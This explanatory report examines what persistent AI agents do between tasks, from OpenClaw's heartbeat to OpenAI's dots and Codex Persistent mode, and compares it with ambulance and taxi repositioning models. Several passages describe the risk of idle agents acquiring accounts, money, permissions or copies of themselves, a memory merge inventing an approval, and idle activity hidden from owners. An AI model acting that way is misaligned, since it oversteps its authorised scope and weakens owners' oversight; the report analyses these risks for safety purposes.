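# What general-purpose AI agents do between assigned tasks, and how to keep it safe

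## What happens when an agent has no assignment

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result, and picks the next action until the job is done. Most agents then stop, but a *persistent agent* keeps its memory, tools and permissions from one assignment to the next, and a timer or an incoming message can start it again even when nobody has asked it for anything. Its *idle time* is the period when it has no assigned task.

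Persistent agents became ordinary consumer products during 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer, drew attention to them early in the year, and by December OpenAI was offering its own version to ChatGPT subscribers around the world. Much of what these agents do between tasks is harmless, and some of it is useful. The safety worry is that an owner may not want an agent to collect many of the things that would help it with later tasks, such as money, accounts, computing power or wider permissions.

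No established literature covers idle time in AI agents. Operations researchers have long studied where to station ambulances between calls, AI safety researchers have argued over why a capable system might gather resources, and developers document their own products. Connecting these sources requires inference, and the resulting conclusions deserve less trust than published results.

### One wake-up from start to finish

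Agents that feel "always-on" to their users are asleep most of the time, as Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains. During sleep, the model does not run and uses no tokens, the units of text by which developers pay for a model. Only a clock, a list of incoming events and some stored files exist between wake-ups.

Suppose an agent handles bookings for a small guesthouse. A timer fires or an email arrives, and the event goes into a queue. A separate program takes it from the queue and starts the model. The software then opens a session, which is a transcript of messages and tool calls, and gives the model its instructions, its notes from earlier occasions and the new event. The agent may answer a guest's question about parking, or it may find that nothing needs doing. Either way, the software saves a record of what happened and the agent goes idle again. Anthropic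 calls this whole process a run. It recommends the queue because two events that arrived together could otherwise start two competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

A *wake-up* occurs each time a timer or an event starts the model during idle time. Developers call a regular timed wake-up a *heartbeat*.

A language model carries nothing over from one run to the next by itself, so the guesthouse agent's only memory of last Tuesday is what an earlier run wrote in the saved notes. If the notes change, the agent may act differently the next time it wakes up, even though the model, the timer and the owner's instructions are the same.

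Anthropic lists five parts around the model in such a system: the event inbox, timers, memory, permissions, and an outbox through which work reaches the user. The permissions define the agent's *scope*, the actions and resources that its operator (the person or organisation running it) has authorised. None of this is conceptually new, and Anthropic writes of a "resurgence" of these agents, which it attributes to better judgement in recent models and falling prices. Its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and 40% less on typical workloads. Price matters a lot when a design starts a model dozens of times a day and most of those runs find that nothing has changed.

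### Idle, waiting or still working

Press coverage tends to use "always-on" for three different conditions. An agent may be working on a job that takes all night, such as moving a large program to a new database. It may have finished its part of a job and be waiting for a result. Idle time is only the third condition, in which the job is over and the owner has gone, but a timer starts the model anyway.

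An agent can do more than one of these in a single afternoon. A commentary called *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* works through a scenario built from instructions in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to repair an unreliable software test. Codex repairs it, then wakes every few minutes to see whether the project's automatic checks have passed. When they fail, it reads the logs, traces the failure to a network fault and goes back to sleep. All of this is waiting within a task, because Codex is still confirming the repair the user asked for. Once the checks pass, Codex reports success, adds that the same file contains two more instances of the flaw, and asks whether it should fix those too. Only this last step is idle behaviour, because the user hadn't asked Codex to look for more flaws and it has started to find work for itself. A headline about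 a coding agent that works "24/7" would leave out this distinction.

Standing requests are harder to classify as assigned or unassigned work. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, describes a user giving one of OpenAI's agents a standing assignment to watch an internet bill. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI mentions catching an unexpected rise in that bill just after promising that the agents will "find ways to help before you ask". If the user asked the agent to watch the bill, each check is part of one very long task; otherwise, the agent chose the work in its idle time. The agent could take the same actions in both cases, including a search for a cheaper plan, so an observer would need to know whether a person had specified the work beforehand. This distinction is an inference that neither source makes.

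### Who sets the alarm and who supplies the task list

*Fix the Code* proposes sorting background agents by who decides when the agent next runs and who decides what it does then. These criteria are more useful than most product labels, but the commentary's chart is incomplete. It puts timers and stopping conditions that people set, along with duties fixed in code, on one side, and a model that controls both schedule and work on the other. It omits agents that run on a fixed schedule but choose their own work, as at least two real products do.

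| | People or fixed code supply the task list | The model supplies the task list |
|---|---|---|
| **People or fixed code set the alarm** | Hermes `/heartbeat` | ChatGPT Pulse (retired); OpenClaw's heartbeat with no checklist |
| **The model sets the alarm** | `/goal` in Codex and Claude Code | Persistent mode in Codex (in testing) |

Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, is the simplest case. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes how a user enters an interval and an instruction, such as checking a deployment every ten minutes and reporting meaningful changes. When the interval has passed and the conversation is idle, the software sends the instruction to the model as though the user had just typed it. The model has to judge which changes are meaningful, but it doesn't choose the task or when to do it.

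ChatGPT Pulse still ran on a fixed schedule, but it chose its own subjects for the personal briefing it prepared each day. Adam Fry, who led the product at OpenAI, told Platformer that his team had built it to "think proactively" and "do work asynchronously for you". OpenAI launched Pulse in September 2025 and retired it on 17 June 2026. According to *Fix the Code*, it padded briefings with matters users had settled weeks earlier and misjudged when to interrupt. The useful parts went into scheduled tasks that users set up themselves, so users again chose what the agent worked on.

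The `/goal` commands in Codex and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reverse the arrangement. A person sets a goal, such as getting every part of a program to compile cleanly after a change, and the agent repeats its work at its own pace until it meets that goal. This fits the box in the table only loosely, because an agent pursuing an unfinished goal is still on a task. `/goal` is therefore an example of a model controlling its own timing, but not of what a model does when idle.

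Persistent mode leaves both decisions to the model, and they require judgement that models have not always had. *Fix the Code* cites ProAgentBench, a test drawn from more than 28,000 real events. The highest accuracy at deciding whether to offer help at a given moment was 64.4%, while guessing would score 50% if the two answers were equally common. Newer models may do better, but an agent that wakes every two minutes faces that decision hundreds of times a day.

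Since 29 September 2026, changes in a connected app have been able to start an automation in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT — یادداشت‌های انتشار*. When the trigger is a new message in a channel, whoever posts the message in effect starts the automation.

### OpenClaw's heartbeat

Peter Steinberger, the founder of the software company PSPDFKit, first published the AI agent OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, according to the United Nations University article *The lobster in the machine*. OpenClaw can read files, browse the web, send email and run commands on its owner's machine. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* credits it with prompting the larger companies to pursue always-on assistants.

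OpenClaw's heartbeat has shipped in several forms. The January 2026 default, which appears in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), woke the model every 30 minutes with an instruction to read a checklist file if there was one, "consider outstanding tasks" and check up on its human now and then during the day. By May, the default instruction in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* was narrower. It told the model to follow the checklist strictly and added, "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." If nothing needed attention, the model was to reply with a fixed acknowledgement, which the software then discarded. The same page still explained the older, looser phrases, so an owner who read only that explanation would have expected the agent to take more initiative than it did.

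Owners could also accidentally change how much freedom the agent had, because emptying the checklist file and deleting it feel like the same act to most people but had opposite effects. If the file was empty, OpenClaw skipped the wake-up to save money. If there was no file, the wake-up went ahead and, according to the documentation, "the model decides what to do".

Each wake-up was a full run of the model and by default included the whole conversation history, which OpenClaw estimated at around 100,000 tokens. At 48 wake-ups a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens, if every wake-up goes ahead and the history stays that size. Starting each wake-up in a fresh session cut this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per wake-up, or at most 240,000 a day. Operators therefore have a financial reason, separate from any safety reason, to let an idle agent see less of its history.

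By late November 2026 OpenClaw had merged the heartbeat into its general system for scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a first-time setup that creates one job, named "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes, waits until the agent has no foreground work and reports to the owner by direct message. A private scratch note attached to the job replaces the checklist file. As before, an empty note cancels the check but a missing one does not. The agent can edit the note during a run, so it may revise a task list the owner wrote. This puts the design somewhere between the two columns of the table.

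### OpenAI's dots

Dots are the largest commercial test of the idea so far. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 and described them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". According to the OpenAI release notes, a user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do unasked. The dot then keeps working between conversations. Keverenge (2026) reported at the launch, in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, that each dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser and that plugins link it to any of over 4,000 apps.

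At launch, dots went only to some of OpenAI's more expensive plans, and large organisations on the Enterprise plan received a trial version that was off by default. Nine weeks later, on 2 December, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and turned them on by default for Enterprise. In between, the company let dots send unprompted text messages to some users in the United States and make purchases that the user approves one at a time. An activity view lists what a dot is doing, what it has finished and what it is still watching in the background, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026). Some announced features had not arrived by then. Keverenge lists email addresses for dots as coming soon and help during live meetings as in development. If incoming mail can start a run, an email address would let outsiders directly activate someone else's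 agent.

Much of what OpenAI advertises is background research. In its examples, a dot searches several websites for apartments that fit a budget, and looks for sales leads while a small business grows. In another, the dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot needs no further permission to read what it already has access to, but it needs a person's approval for the step that affects someone else. These are the vendor's own examples, so they show what OpenAI intends but not how often a real dot does such things or how often users welcome the help.

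### Persistent mode in Codex

Persistent mode attracted more dramatic coverage than dots but, on the available evidence, reached far fewer people. WIRED found it on 27 August 2026 in the public code of Codex's command-line version. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* (2026) distinguishes a setting that lets the agent work for longer, a feature called Proactivity that lets it create its own follow-up tasks, and a tool for messaging the user unasked, which it is meant to use "sparingly". Proactivity would keep the agent working after an assigned task ends, while the setting alone would only make tasks longer.

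According to *Fix the Code*, the instructions in the code tell the model to look for useful follow-up work if the system starts it again without a new request. Before each sleep, it writes down its goal, the recent state of the work, what would count as finished, and when to check next. It wakes every one to three minutes while work is active and less often when progress slows. Running persistently does not widen its scope.

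None of this had shipped by the end of August. The menu entry appeared in early test builds but not in the stable release, and OpenAI had disabled the option on its servers. A spokesperson confirmed the testing but said the company had "no immediate plans to launch it". The ChatGPT release notes from September to November announce many Codex features but not Persistent mode, though Codex also has separate release notes. Dots launched publicly a month after the discovery, with a similar promise of progress between conversations. The code for Persistent mode is good evidence of what OpenAI's engineers thought an idle agent should do, but it is no evidence of how idle agents actually behave.

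### Tidying memory

One idle activity is housekeeping. *Fix the Code* describes a routine called auto-dream, found in leaked source code for Claude Code. Every 24 hours, if at least five sessions have accumulated, the software starts a second agent to consolidate the first one's memories. No user requests this, but it is the least autonomous kind of background work because code fixes both the schedule and the task. It is unclear from the leaked code how many users had the routine switched on.

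OpenAI's counterpart, Dreaming V3, began reaching paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026, according to Digital Applied's *ChatGPT 'Dreaming V3' Memory* (2026), a commercial blog's summary of OpenAI's announcement. A background process automatically builds the system's memory of a user, replacing the older list of saved facts. Factual recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8%, according to OpenAI's own figures as reported in the blog.

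Memory work can cause harm in later runs, although it looks safe because neither process sends a message or spends money. Suppose a consolidation run merges "the owner approved this refund" with several similar notes into "the owner approves refunds". No alert would be raised during the run, and the next agent to wake would start with a permission that nobody gave. This example is invented, but the same error could happen in any persistent agent, because they all have notes that guide later runs.

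### What an operator needs to know

Someone about to leave a persistent agent running first has to ask what it will do. Product pages offer examples and settings, but no prediction of the agent's behavior. Gizmodo remarked that the value of self-assigned work depends on how well the agent predicts what should come next. Ambulance dispatchers face much the same problem when a crew is free, and they can draw on several decades of mathematics.

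The operator then has to decide which of the agent's likely behaviours are acceptable. *Preparation* is anything an agent does in idle time to perform better on later tasks, such as reading a shop's refund policy or tidying old notes. *Acquisition* is preparation that increases what the agent holds or controls, such as opening an account, obtaining a new permission or starting a copy of itself. An agent could honestly give the same reason for acquisition as for other preparation, that it would be readier for the next request.

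Under OpenClaw's default settings in May 2026, an owner might not have known what an agent did when it woke up without an assignment. The chat history hid the heartbeat's instruction and the all-clear reply, and a wake-up sent no message to an outside channel unless the owner had chosen one. An agent that found nothing to do could therefore have looked the same to its owner as one that spent ten minutes rearranging files before sending the all-clear. This is an inference from the documented settings, not a report of an incident. The underlying transcript could still show the difference if the owner opened it.

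## How operations research positions idle ambulances and vehicles

When an ambulance crew has handed over its patient and no other call is waiting, a dispatcher has to decide where the crew should wait for the next call. Researchers have studied where to station ambulances since the 1960s as part of operations research, the use of mathematics to plan this kind of work. The same mathematics applies to taxis and other vehicles. *Positioning* means rearranging resources already held to meet likely demand sooner.

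### Whether to stay or move

The dispatcher starts from the *state* of the system, which is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In *Exploring Bounds on Ambulance Deployment Policy Performance*, Ni, Hunter and colleagues (2012) include the time, the latest event, the waiting calls and the status of every ambulance, with its origin and destination if it is moving. The dispatcher also needs a *demand forecast*, the probabilities of the calls that may come next. In *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*, Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026) point out that traffic injuries are more frequent in some parts of a city on Friday evenings, so it makes sense to keep more ambulances there at that time.

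The dispatcher must weigh the drawbacks of moving an idle ambulance against the harm of reaching a patient late. Maxwell, Henderson and Topaloglu (2013), in *Tuning Approximate Dynamic Programming Policies for Ambulance Redeployment via Direct Search*, write that crews often consider these moves "at best, a nuisance". Partly for that reason, they consider moving only ambulances that have just become free, whose crews are already on the road. *The dynamic redeployment coverage location model* (2013) also lists crew fatigue as a drawback.

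A service can give each ambulance a home station to which it always returns, so that no one has to decide where to send it after a call. But a layout that is ideal when every ambulance is at home can be far from ideal when a few are out on calls, according to Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2024) in *New Heuristics for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*.

In an invented example, a town has two zones, A and B, and one ambulance, which has just come free in A. It takes 2 minutes to reach a call in the zone it is in and 10 minutes to reach one in the other. The next call will come from B with probability 0.7.

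- If the ambulance waits in A, the average response time is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 minutes.
- If it waits in B, the average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 minutes.

Moving the ambulance shortens response time by 3.2 minutes on average, so the trip is worthwhile if that reduction outweighs the trip's burden on the service.

Whether to move depends on the forecast. If the probability of a call from B is 0.9, the saving doubles to 6.4 minutes. At 0.6 it is only 1.6 minutes, and at 0.5 there is no reason to move. In general, moving saves 16p − 8 minutes, where p is the probability of a call from B. If the trip's drawbacks are equivalent to losing 2 minutes, moving is therefore worthwhile only when p is above 0.625.

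A wrong forecast does no harm if it still leads the dispatcher to the right decision. Suppose the forecast probability is 0.7 and we count the trip as equivalent to 1 extra minute of response time. If the true probability is 0.6, moving the ambulance to B is still correct. If it is 0.4, the average response time is 6.8 minutes from B, compared with 5.2 from A. Including the wasted trip, the mistake is equivalent to 2.6 extra minutes.

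The answer also depends on how the service measures lateness. Maxwell and colleagues count the calls that an ambulance cannot reach within 8 minutes, because contracts with ambulance services usually set a target of this form. In the example, moving to B cuts the chance of a late response from 0.7 to 0.3, so the move improves this measure as well as the average response time. If the drive between zones took 7 minutes instead of 10, moving would still save 2 minutes on average but would not reduce the number of late calls.

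The example leaves out the possibility that a call comes in while the ambulance is between zones. It counts only the next call, although that call will determine where the ambulance is for the one after it. It also assumes that every call is equally urgent, that traffic never varies, and that the town has only one ambulance. Adding another ambulance can reverse the answer.

### Why a second ambulance adds less than the first

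Suppose B already has an ambulance, which is busy with probability 0.3 when the next call arrives. If the newly free ambulance stays in A, calls from A wait 2 minutes and calls from B wait an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 minutes, which gives an overall average of 3.68 minutes. If it moves to B, the overall average is 4.4 minutes. Staying is now the better choice, even though 70% of the demand is still forecast for B. Moving would shorten the average wait only if the probability of a call from B exceeded about 0.77, even without counting the trip itself.

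Daskin's expected-coverage model, published in the early 1980s, generalises this. Suppose each ambulance is busy with probability q, independently of the others. The k-th ambulance near a zone makes a difference to a call only if the k − 1 ambulances ahead of it are all busy, which has probability q^(k−1), and if it is free itself, which has probability 1 − q. It therefore adds

(1 − q) × q^(k−1)

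to the probability that somebody nearby can respond. For q = 0.3, the first ambulance adds 0.70, the second 0.21 and the third 0.063. Together the three cover 97.3% of calls, and a fourth would add less than 2 percentage points.

Returns diminish more slowly when the fleet is busy, so a spare ambulance is worth most to a busy service. For q = 0.6, the first three ambulances add 0.40, 0.24 and 0.144, and a fourth still adds 0.086.

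To compare zones, the dispatcher multiplies these figures by each zone's share of demand. A first ambulance in a zone with 30% of the calls adds 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21. A second ambulance in a zone with the other 70% adds 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.147. The model therefore tends to spread ambulances out, placing several in the same zone only when demand there is very high.

The assumption that ambulances are busy independently of one another is doubtful, because a night with many road accidents occupies many of them at once. Actual coverage is then lower than the formula's estimate.

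Dispatching ambulances to preserve coverage can also make other outcomes worse. Guigues and colleagues describe a 2017 rule by Jagtenberg and colleagues, under which dispatchers send the ambulance whose absence will reduce expected coverage the least. In simulations, this rule led to far fewer late responses than the usual rule of sending the closest ambulance, but the average response time was much longer.

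### Looking beyond the next call

An ambulance's position now affects which calls it takes, which affects where it will come free later, and so on through the shift. Dynamic programming is the standard method for decisions with such long chains of consequences. Each state s has a value J(s), which here is the number of late calls to expect from that point until the end of the planning period, if the dispatcher makes the best decision every time. The values satisfy the equation

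J(s) = the minimum, over all bases x, of the expected value of [cost of the next event + J(next state)]

where the cost is 1 if the next event is a late response and 0 otherwise. A dispatcher who knew J could try each base in turn and pick the one with the lowest total, without having to imagine the rest of the shift.

Nobody can compute J for a real city because there are too many possible states. Maxwell and colleagues note that exact solutions exist only for simplified cases, such as a service with one or two ambulances. They therefore use *approximate* dynamic programming, which replaces J with a formula simple enough to calculate. The method's main application to ambulances comes from the same group's earlier paper, *Approximate dynamic programming for ambulance redeployment* (2010).

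In the 2013 version, the researchers divide the city into areas with one base each and treat each area as if only its own base answered its calls. For each area they calculate the Erlang loss, the long-run share of calls that arrive when all of the base's ambulances are busy. They weight this by the area's share of the city's calls, multiply it by an adjustable coefficient, and add up the results.

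In another invented example of applying this formula, a call occupies an ambulance for an hour on average. North station has one ambulance and receives a call every two hours, while South station has two and receives a call every hour.

- At North, a second ambulance would cut the Erlang loss from 33.3% to 7.7%, so 0.128 fewer calls an hour would find the station empty.
- At South, a third ambulance would cut it from 20% to 6.25%, so 0.138 fewer calls an hour would find the station empty.

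If the coefficients are equal, a newly free ambulance should go to South, even though South already has more. A dispatcher who sent it to the station with the fewest ambulances would get this wrong.

Choosing the coefficients is the hard part. According to *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the 2010 paper set them by least-squares regression on simulated costs. In 2013, Maxwell and colleagues compared regression with direct search, in which a computer tries a set of coefficients, simulates a week or two of ambulance operations, counts the late calls and adjusts the coefficients. They ran both methods on models of Edmonton, with 16 ambulances and 11 bases, and Melbourne, with up to 97 ambulances and 87 bases. The table gives the share of calls that were late.

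| | Edmonton | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
| Every ambulance returns to its home base | 28.4% | 26.7% |
| Redeployment, coefficients from regression | 28.6% | 31.3% |
| Redeployment, best coefficients from direct search | 24.8% | 25.8% |

These gains are substantial, because the researchers found in other simulations that a service with fixed home bases would have to buy, maintain and staff another ambulance around the clock to reduce late calls by one percentage point. However, both cities are stylised, and the researchers call their scenarios "realistic but not real".

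The Melbourne policy that used regression had the same fleet, demand forecast and formula as the best policy, but it did clearly worse than sending every ambulance home. Moving idle ambulances helps only if the dispatcher has a good estimate of what each position is worth.

### A preparedness metric from 2026

Several researchers have looked for a simpler score that a dispatcher could use directly, such as a preparedness metric, which measures how well the available ambulances could respond to future calls. In 2007, Andersson and Värbrand proposed one that divides a weight for each ambulance near a zone by its travel time to the zone, adds up the results and divides the total by the zone's demand. According to Guigues and colleagues, Lee showed in 2011 that choosing ambulances by this score could perform worse than sending the closest one.

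Earlier scores of this type are calculated from the ambulances available at one moment. Guigues and colleagues base their new metric on a model of how the number available at a station changes over time. The model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each change depends only on the present state. Calls arrive at a known average rate, an ambulance leaves for each one, and it returns after a random time. The service incurs a penalty whenever a call arrives and the station has no suitable ambulance left. The metric is the long-run average penalty per unit of time.

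The researchers calculate this figure in advance for each station and each possible number of ambulances there. When an ambulance comes free, the dispatcher uses these figures to send it to the station where it would reduce the penalty most. With only one type of ambulance and one type of call, the calculation reduces to the Erlang loss in the North and South example. The Markov chain becomes useful when a service has both basic and advanced ambulances, and calls that differ in urgency and in the equipment they need.

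The full policy also considers calls in the queue. It adds up the immediate penalty for each possible response, the penalty for leaving a call waiting and the change in preparedness across all stations, then picks the combination with the lowest total. The service chooses how much weight to give future calls relative to present ones.

Guigues and colleagues compared the policy with nine earlier ones in simulations based on emergency calls in Rio de Janeiro between January 2016 and February 2018. They gave each policy a penalty for delays, weighting each minute four times as heavily for a high-priority call as for a low-priority one, and added a penalty for sending the less suitable type of ambulance. The new policy had the lowest average total penalty in most of the tests, and its response times were among the best.

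It performed worse when there were few ambulances. The metric treats each station as independent, which is reasonable when most calls get an ambulance from nearby. In a fleet that is too small, ambulances constantly cross the city to cover for one another, so the metric is no longer accurate. Two of Lee's older policies seemed the safest choices then, although no policy was consistently best.

The advance calculation took about four days for a fleet of 16 ambulances, and each decision then took a few milliseconds. For larger fleets, the researchers stopped counting at eight ambulances of each type per station, because a station almost never has more and they found that extra ones add very little.

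### Idle cars in Hamburg and New York

Ride-sharing companies have the same problem with many more vehicles. Without repositioning, cars drop passengers in quiet areas and sit idle there, while the company turns away customers elsewhere because no car can reach them in time. *Idle vehicle repositioning for dynamic ride-sharing* (Pouls, Meyer and Ahuja, 2020) tests a way of moving idle cars before demand appears.

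Every three minutes, their program uses a forecast of trip requests in each square kilometre over the next half hour to decide how many idle cars to send from each square to each other square. It has three goals, in strict order of priority: to cover as much of the forecast demand as possible, with extra weight on the busiest squares; to make as few moves as possible; and to keep driving times short. If the cars can already cover all the expected requests from where they are, none moves. In one New York simulation, most of the fleet stayed idle between two and four in the morning.

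The researchers replayed real taxi trips from a Wednesday and a Sunday in Hamburg, New York City and Manhattan. On the Wednesday, Hamburg had about 13,600 requests and New York City about 376,500. For each place, they estimated a fleet size that could serve about 95% of requests (90 cars in Hamburg and 1,300 in New York City), then tested fleets up to 20% smaller or larger. They also simulated a reactive rule that sends the nearest idle car to any place where the company has just turned a customer away. The table compares the forecast-driven program's performance with that rule's, averaged over the days and fleet sizes.

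| | Hamburg | New York City | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in share of requests rejected (percentage points) | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Fall in average customer wait | 16.6% (66 seconds) | 9.9% (23 seconds) | 13.2% (31 seconds) |
| Rise in vehicle travel time | 11.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

Across all three datasets, the share of rejected requests fell by 2.5 percentage points and waits fell by 13.2%. In New York City and Manhattan, the extra driving was roughly in line with the extra customers served. In Hamburg, it was higher relative to the extra customers, partly because the program now served people in remote areas who had gone without a car under the reactive rule.

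Larger fleets benefited more from the forecast. At rush hour, every car in a small fleet may be occupied, leaving none to reposition. The benefit of planning ahead therefore depends on having spare cars.

### What a poor forecast costs

The figures in the table come from simulations with a perfect forecast, in which the program was given the number of requests each square would produce in the next half hour. No company has that information, so Pouls and colleagues repeated the tests with a naive forecast, which used demand in the last half hour as the prediction for the next. The results were almost the same, with the share of rejected requests rising by 0.06 percentage points and waits by 0.2%.

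Forecasts may matter more than these results suggest. The researchers point out that they tested only small errors, because the naive forecast was very accurate over such a short period. They left larger errors, and the bad moves these might cause, to future work. Their program also makes a new plan every three minutes, which probably limits the damage from any single mistake.

A study of Dhaka suggests that uncertainty does more harm when a decision is hard to reverse. Boutilier and Chan (2018), in *Ambulance Emergency Response Optimization in Developing Countries*, looked for the best places for permanent ambulance outposts in a city that had no central ambulance service and no records of past emergency calls. They estimated demand from census data and a survey of hospital arrivals, and predicted traffic using data from five vehicles they fitted with GPS devices for 30 days.

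Boutilier and Chan then compared a plan that treated the predicted demand and travel times as certain with one that chose outposts that would work reasonably well across a range of possibilities. The second plan reduced median response times by up to 33% and the worst response times by up to 45%, and it performed about as well as a plan with perfect information. Most of the harm therefore came from ignoring the uncertainty in the estimates, which Boutilier and Chan could avoid without improving the estimates themselves.

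A cautious dispatcher in the two-zone town would apply the same principle. If the chance of a call from B could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and the trip is expensive, it may be better to wait for another call or two before moving.

### Who decides the size of the fleet

All of these real-time models take the number of vehicles as given. Maxwell and colleagues write that redeployment can improve response times "within current resources", and the only action their model allows is to send a newly free ambulance to one of a list of bases. The number of ambulances on duty in their Melbourne model varies between 65 and 97 over the day, but it follows a shift timetable that the policy cannot change. In the program by Pouls and colleagues, the number of cars leaving a square cannot exceed the number of idle cars in it, and the researchers set the fleet size before each simulation.

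The objective would not keep the fleet small without this condition. In the expected-coverage formula, each additional ambulance adds less coverage than the one before, but always adds some. The Erlang loss also falls with every ambulance added. A dispatcher who could get ambulances free and cared only about late calls would therefore always want another one. This is an inference from the formulas, since none of these papers considers a dispatcher who can buy ambulances. In the models, the dispatcher doesn't accumulate ambulances because acquiring them isn't a permitted action.

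Other models do choose the quantity, but they are tools for the people who plan and pay for the service. The location set covering problem is to find the smallest number of stations that can cover a whole region, whereas in the maximal covering problem the number is fixed and only the locations are chosen. *The dynamic redeployment coverage location model* describes a method that minimises both the number of ambulances and the number of moves in a shift. Stock-building models such as the newsvendor model also set quantities, and they include the cost of having too much. Boutilier and Chan also treated fleet size as a planning decision when they calculated that a well-planned network could match Dhaka's existing performance with about half as many ambulances.

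Ni and colleagues describe a way to tell when a service can no longer reduce late calls much by positioning its ambulances better. They simulate an imaginary service that always has at least as many ambulances free as the real one and always has them in the best places for the next call. No real policy can have fewer late calls than this service, so its result sets a lower limit. In one realistic city, an actual policy came within about 2% of the limit, so it was close to the best possible. In another, the gap was about 10%, either because the policy could have been better or because the estimated limit was too low.

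If even the limit misses the service's target, no arrangement of the existing ambulances will reach it. Guigues and colleagues similarly said that the main problem for their smallest fleets in Rio was "lack of [emergency medical service] resources", not the dispatching policy. A dispatcher can report such a shortage, but whoever controls the budget has to decide whether to buy another ambulance.

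## Applying the positioning models to AI agents

An AI agent with no task can prepare for the next one, much as a dispatcher moves a free ambulance closer to where the next call is likely to come from. In this comparison, the task is the call, the delay before the agent can do useful work is the travel time, and the agent's position is everything it already has available when the task arrives.

When a guest writes to the guesthouse agent about arriving late, the agent may have to start up a computer, log in to the booking site and read the house rules before it can draft a reply. It could have done any of this in its idle time.

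| Part of the agent's position | Guesthouse example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded context | Next week's bookings, already in the model's input | Storage, charged by the hour |
| Notes | A summary of the house rules | Tokens to write it, and errors if the rules change |
| Drafts | A reply about late arrivals | Tokens, wasted if nobody asks |
| Installed tools | A translation program | Set-up and updates |
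| Open sessions | A login to the booking site | Greater exposure to intruders |
| Reserved computing power | A machine that is already running | Rent |

This mapping from ambulance models to persistent agents is an inference, and so are the conclusions drawn from it. However, engineers have already measured several parts of the mapping.

### What it costs to be ready

*Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) describes a Google service that gives agents sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. Creating a sandbox from scratch can take seconds, so the service keeps a pool of them running and can deliver 90% of requested sandboxes within 200 milliseconds. It also suspends idle agents and resumes them in seconds.

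A running sandbox costs money even if no agent uses it. This is its *holding cost*, the cost of keeping a resource unused for a period. Loaded context also has a holding cost. Google charges $4.50 an hour to store a million tokens for its third-generation Pro model, and $0.50 for the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash until the end of 2026. In return, rereading the stored text costs a tenth of the usual price.

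Whether storage is worthwhile depends on how often the agent wakes. OpenClaw estimates that a full conversation history is 100,000 tokens. On the Pro model, storing that history costs 45 cents an hour and saves 18 cents per wake-up, so it saves money only if the agent wakes more than 2.5 times an hour. On Flash, storage costs 5 cents an hour and saves almost 7 cents per wake-up, so one wake-up an hour is enough. At these prices, an agent with a 30-minute heartbeat should keep its history loaded on Flash but not on Pro, unless a faster start is worth the extra cost.

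The system in *GearUp* (2026), which runs AI models on demand, uses a formula for this kind of decision. When a container (a packaged program with everything it needs to run) becomes idle, the system picks the waiting time D that minimises

D × (cost of keeping the container per second) + (cost of a cold start) × (probability that the next request comes after D)

Suppose that keeping a container running costs 1 unit a minute and a cold start costs 30. If the next request has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 minutes, keeping the container for that long has an expected cost of 10 + 15 = 25 units, compared with 30 for shutting it down immediately. If the chance is only 20%, keeping it has an expected cost of 10 + 24 = 34 units, so the system should shut it down immediately.

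Norgren (2026), in *Speculative Pre-Positioning*, comes closest to the ambulance models. While a server waits for the next request in a session, it does the opening part of the computation in advance. The expected delay is then

h × (delay when prepared) + (1 − h) × (ordinary delay)

where h is the hit rate, the fraction of preparations that a request uses before new data makes them obsolete. In Norgren's measurements, a prepared answer took about 1 millisecond, while a server that had only stored the earlier text took about 39. An ambulance that moves the wrong way takes longer to reach the patient, but a wasted preparation here costs only energy, because the server stops preparing as soon as a request arrives. The quickest answers do carry a risk, since the server computes them before it has seen the question. Roughly 87% of them were right with a larger model, and a smaller model was never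 confident enough to use them.

### Sleep-time compute

Preparation can also include reasoning. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split each test problem into a context, such as a document or the set-up of a puzzle, and a question. A model normally receives both together. The researchers first give it only the context and instruct it to predict what might come next and write down any useful inferences. This produces a new context, which the model uses to answer the question when it arrives, with fewer tokens than it would otherwise need.

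One of the contexts describes a game in which two players take turns removing either 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The model is later asked how many stack sizes, up to 2,024 tokens, guarantee a win for the second player. It can work out which player wins from each stack size before it reads the question.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on school-level word problems and on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, using models from 2024 and early 2025. With preparation, the models reached the same accuracy using about a fifth as many tokens after receiving the question. Further preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and up to 18% on AIME, although OpenAI's o1 model gained little.

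The fivefold saving excludes the tokens the model used to prepare. To measure the total cost, the researchers assumed that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting, because fast service is expensive. With ten questions about the same context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. Preparation was much less worthwhile with one or two questions.

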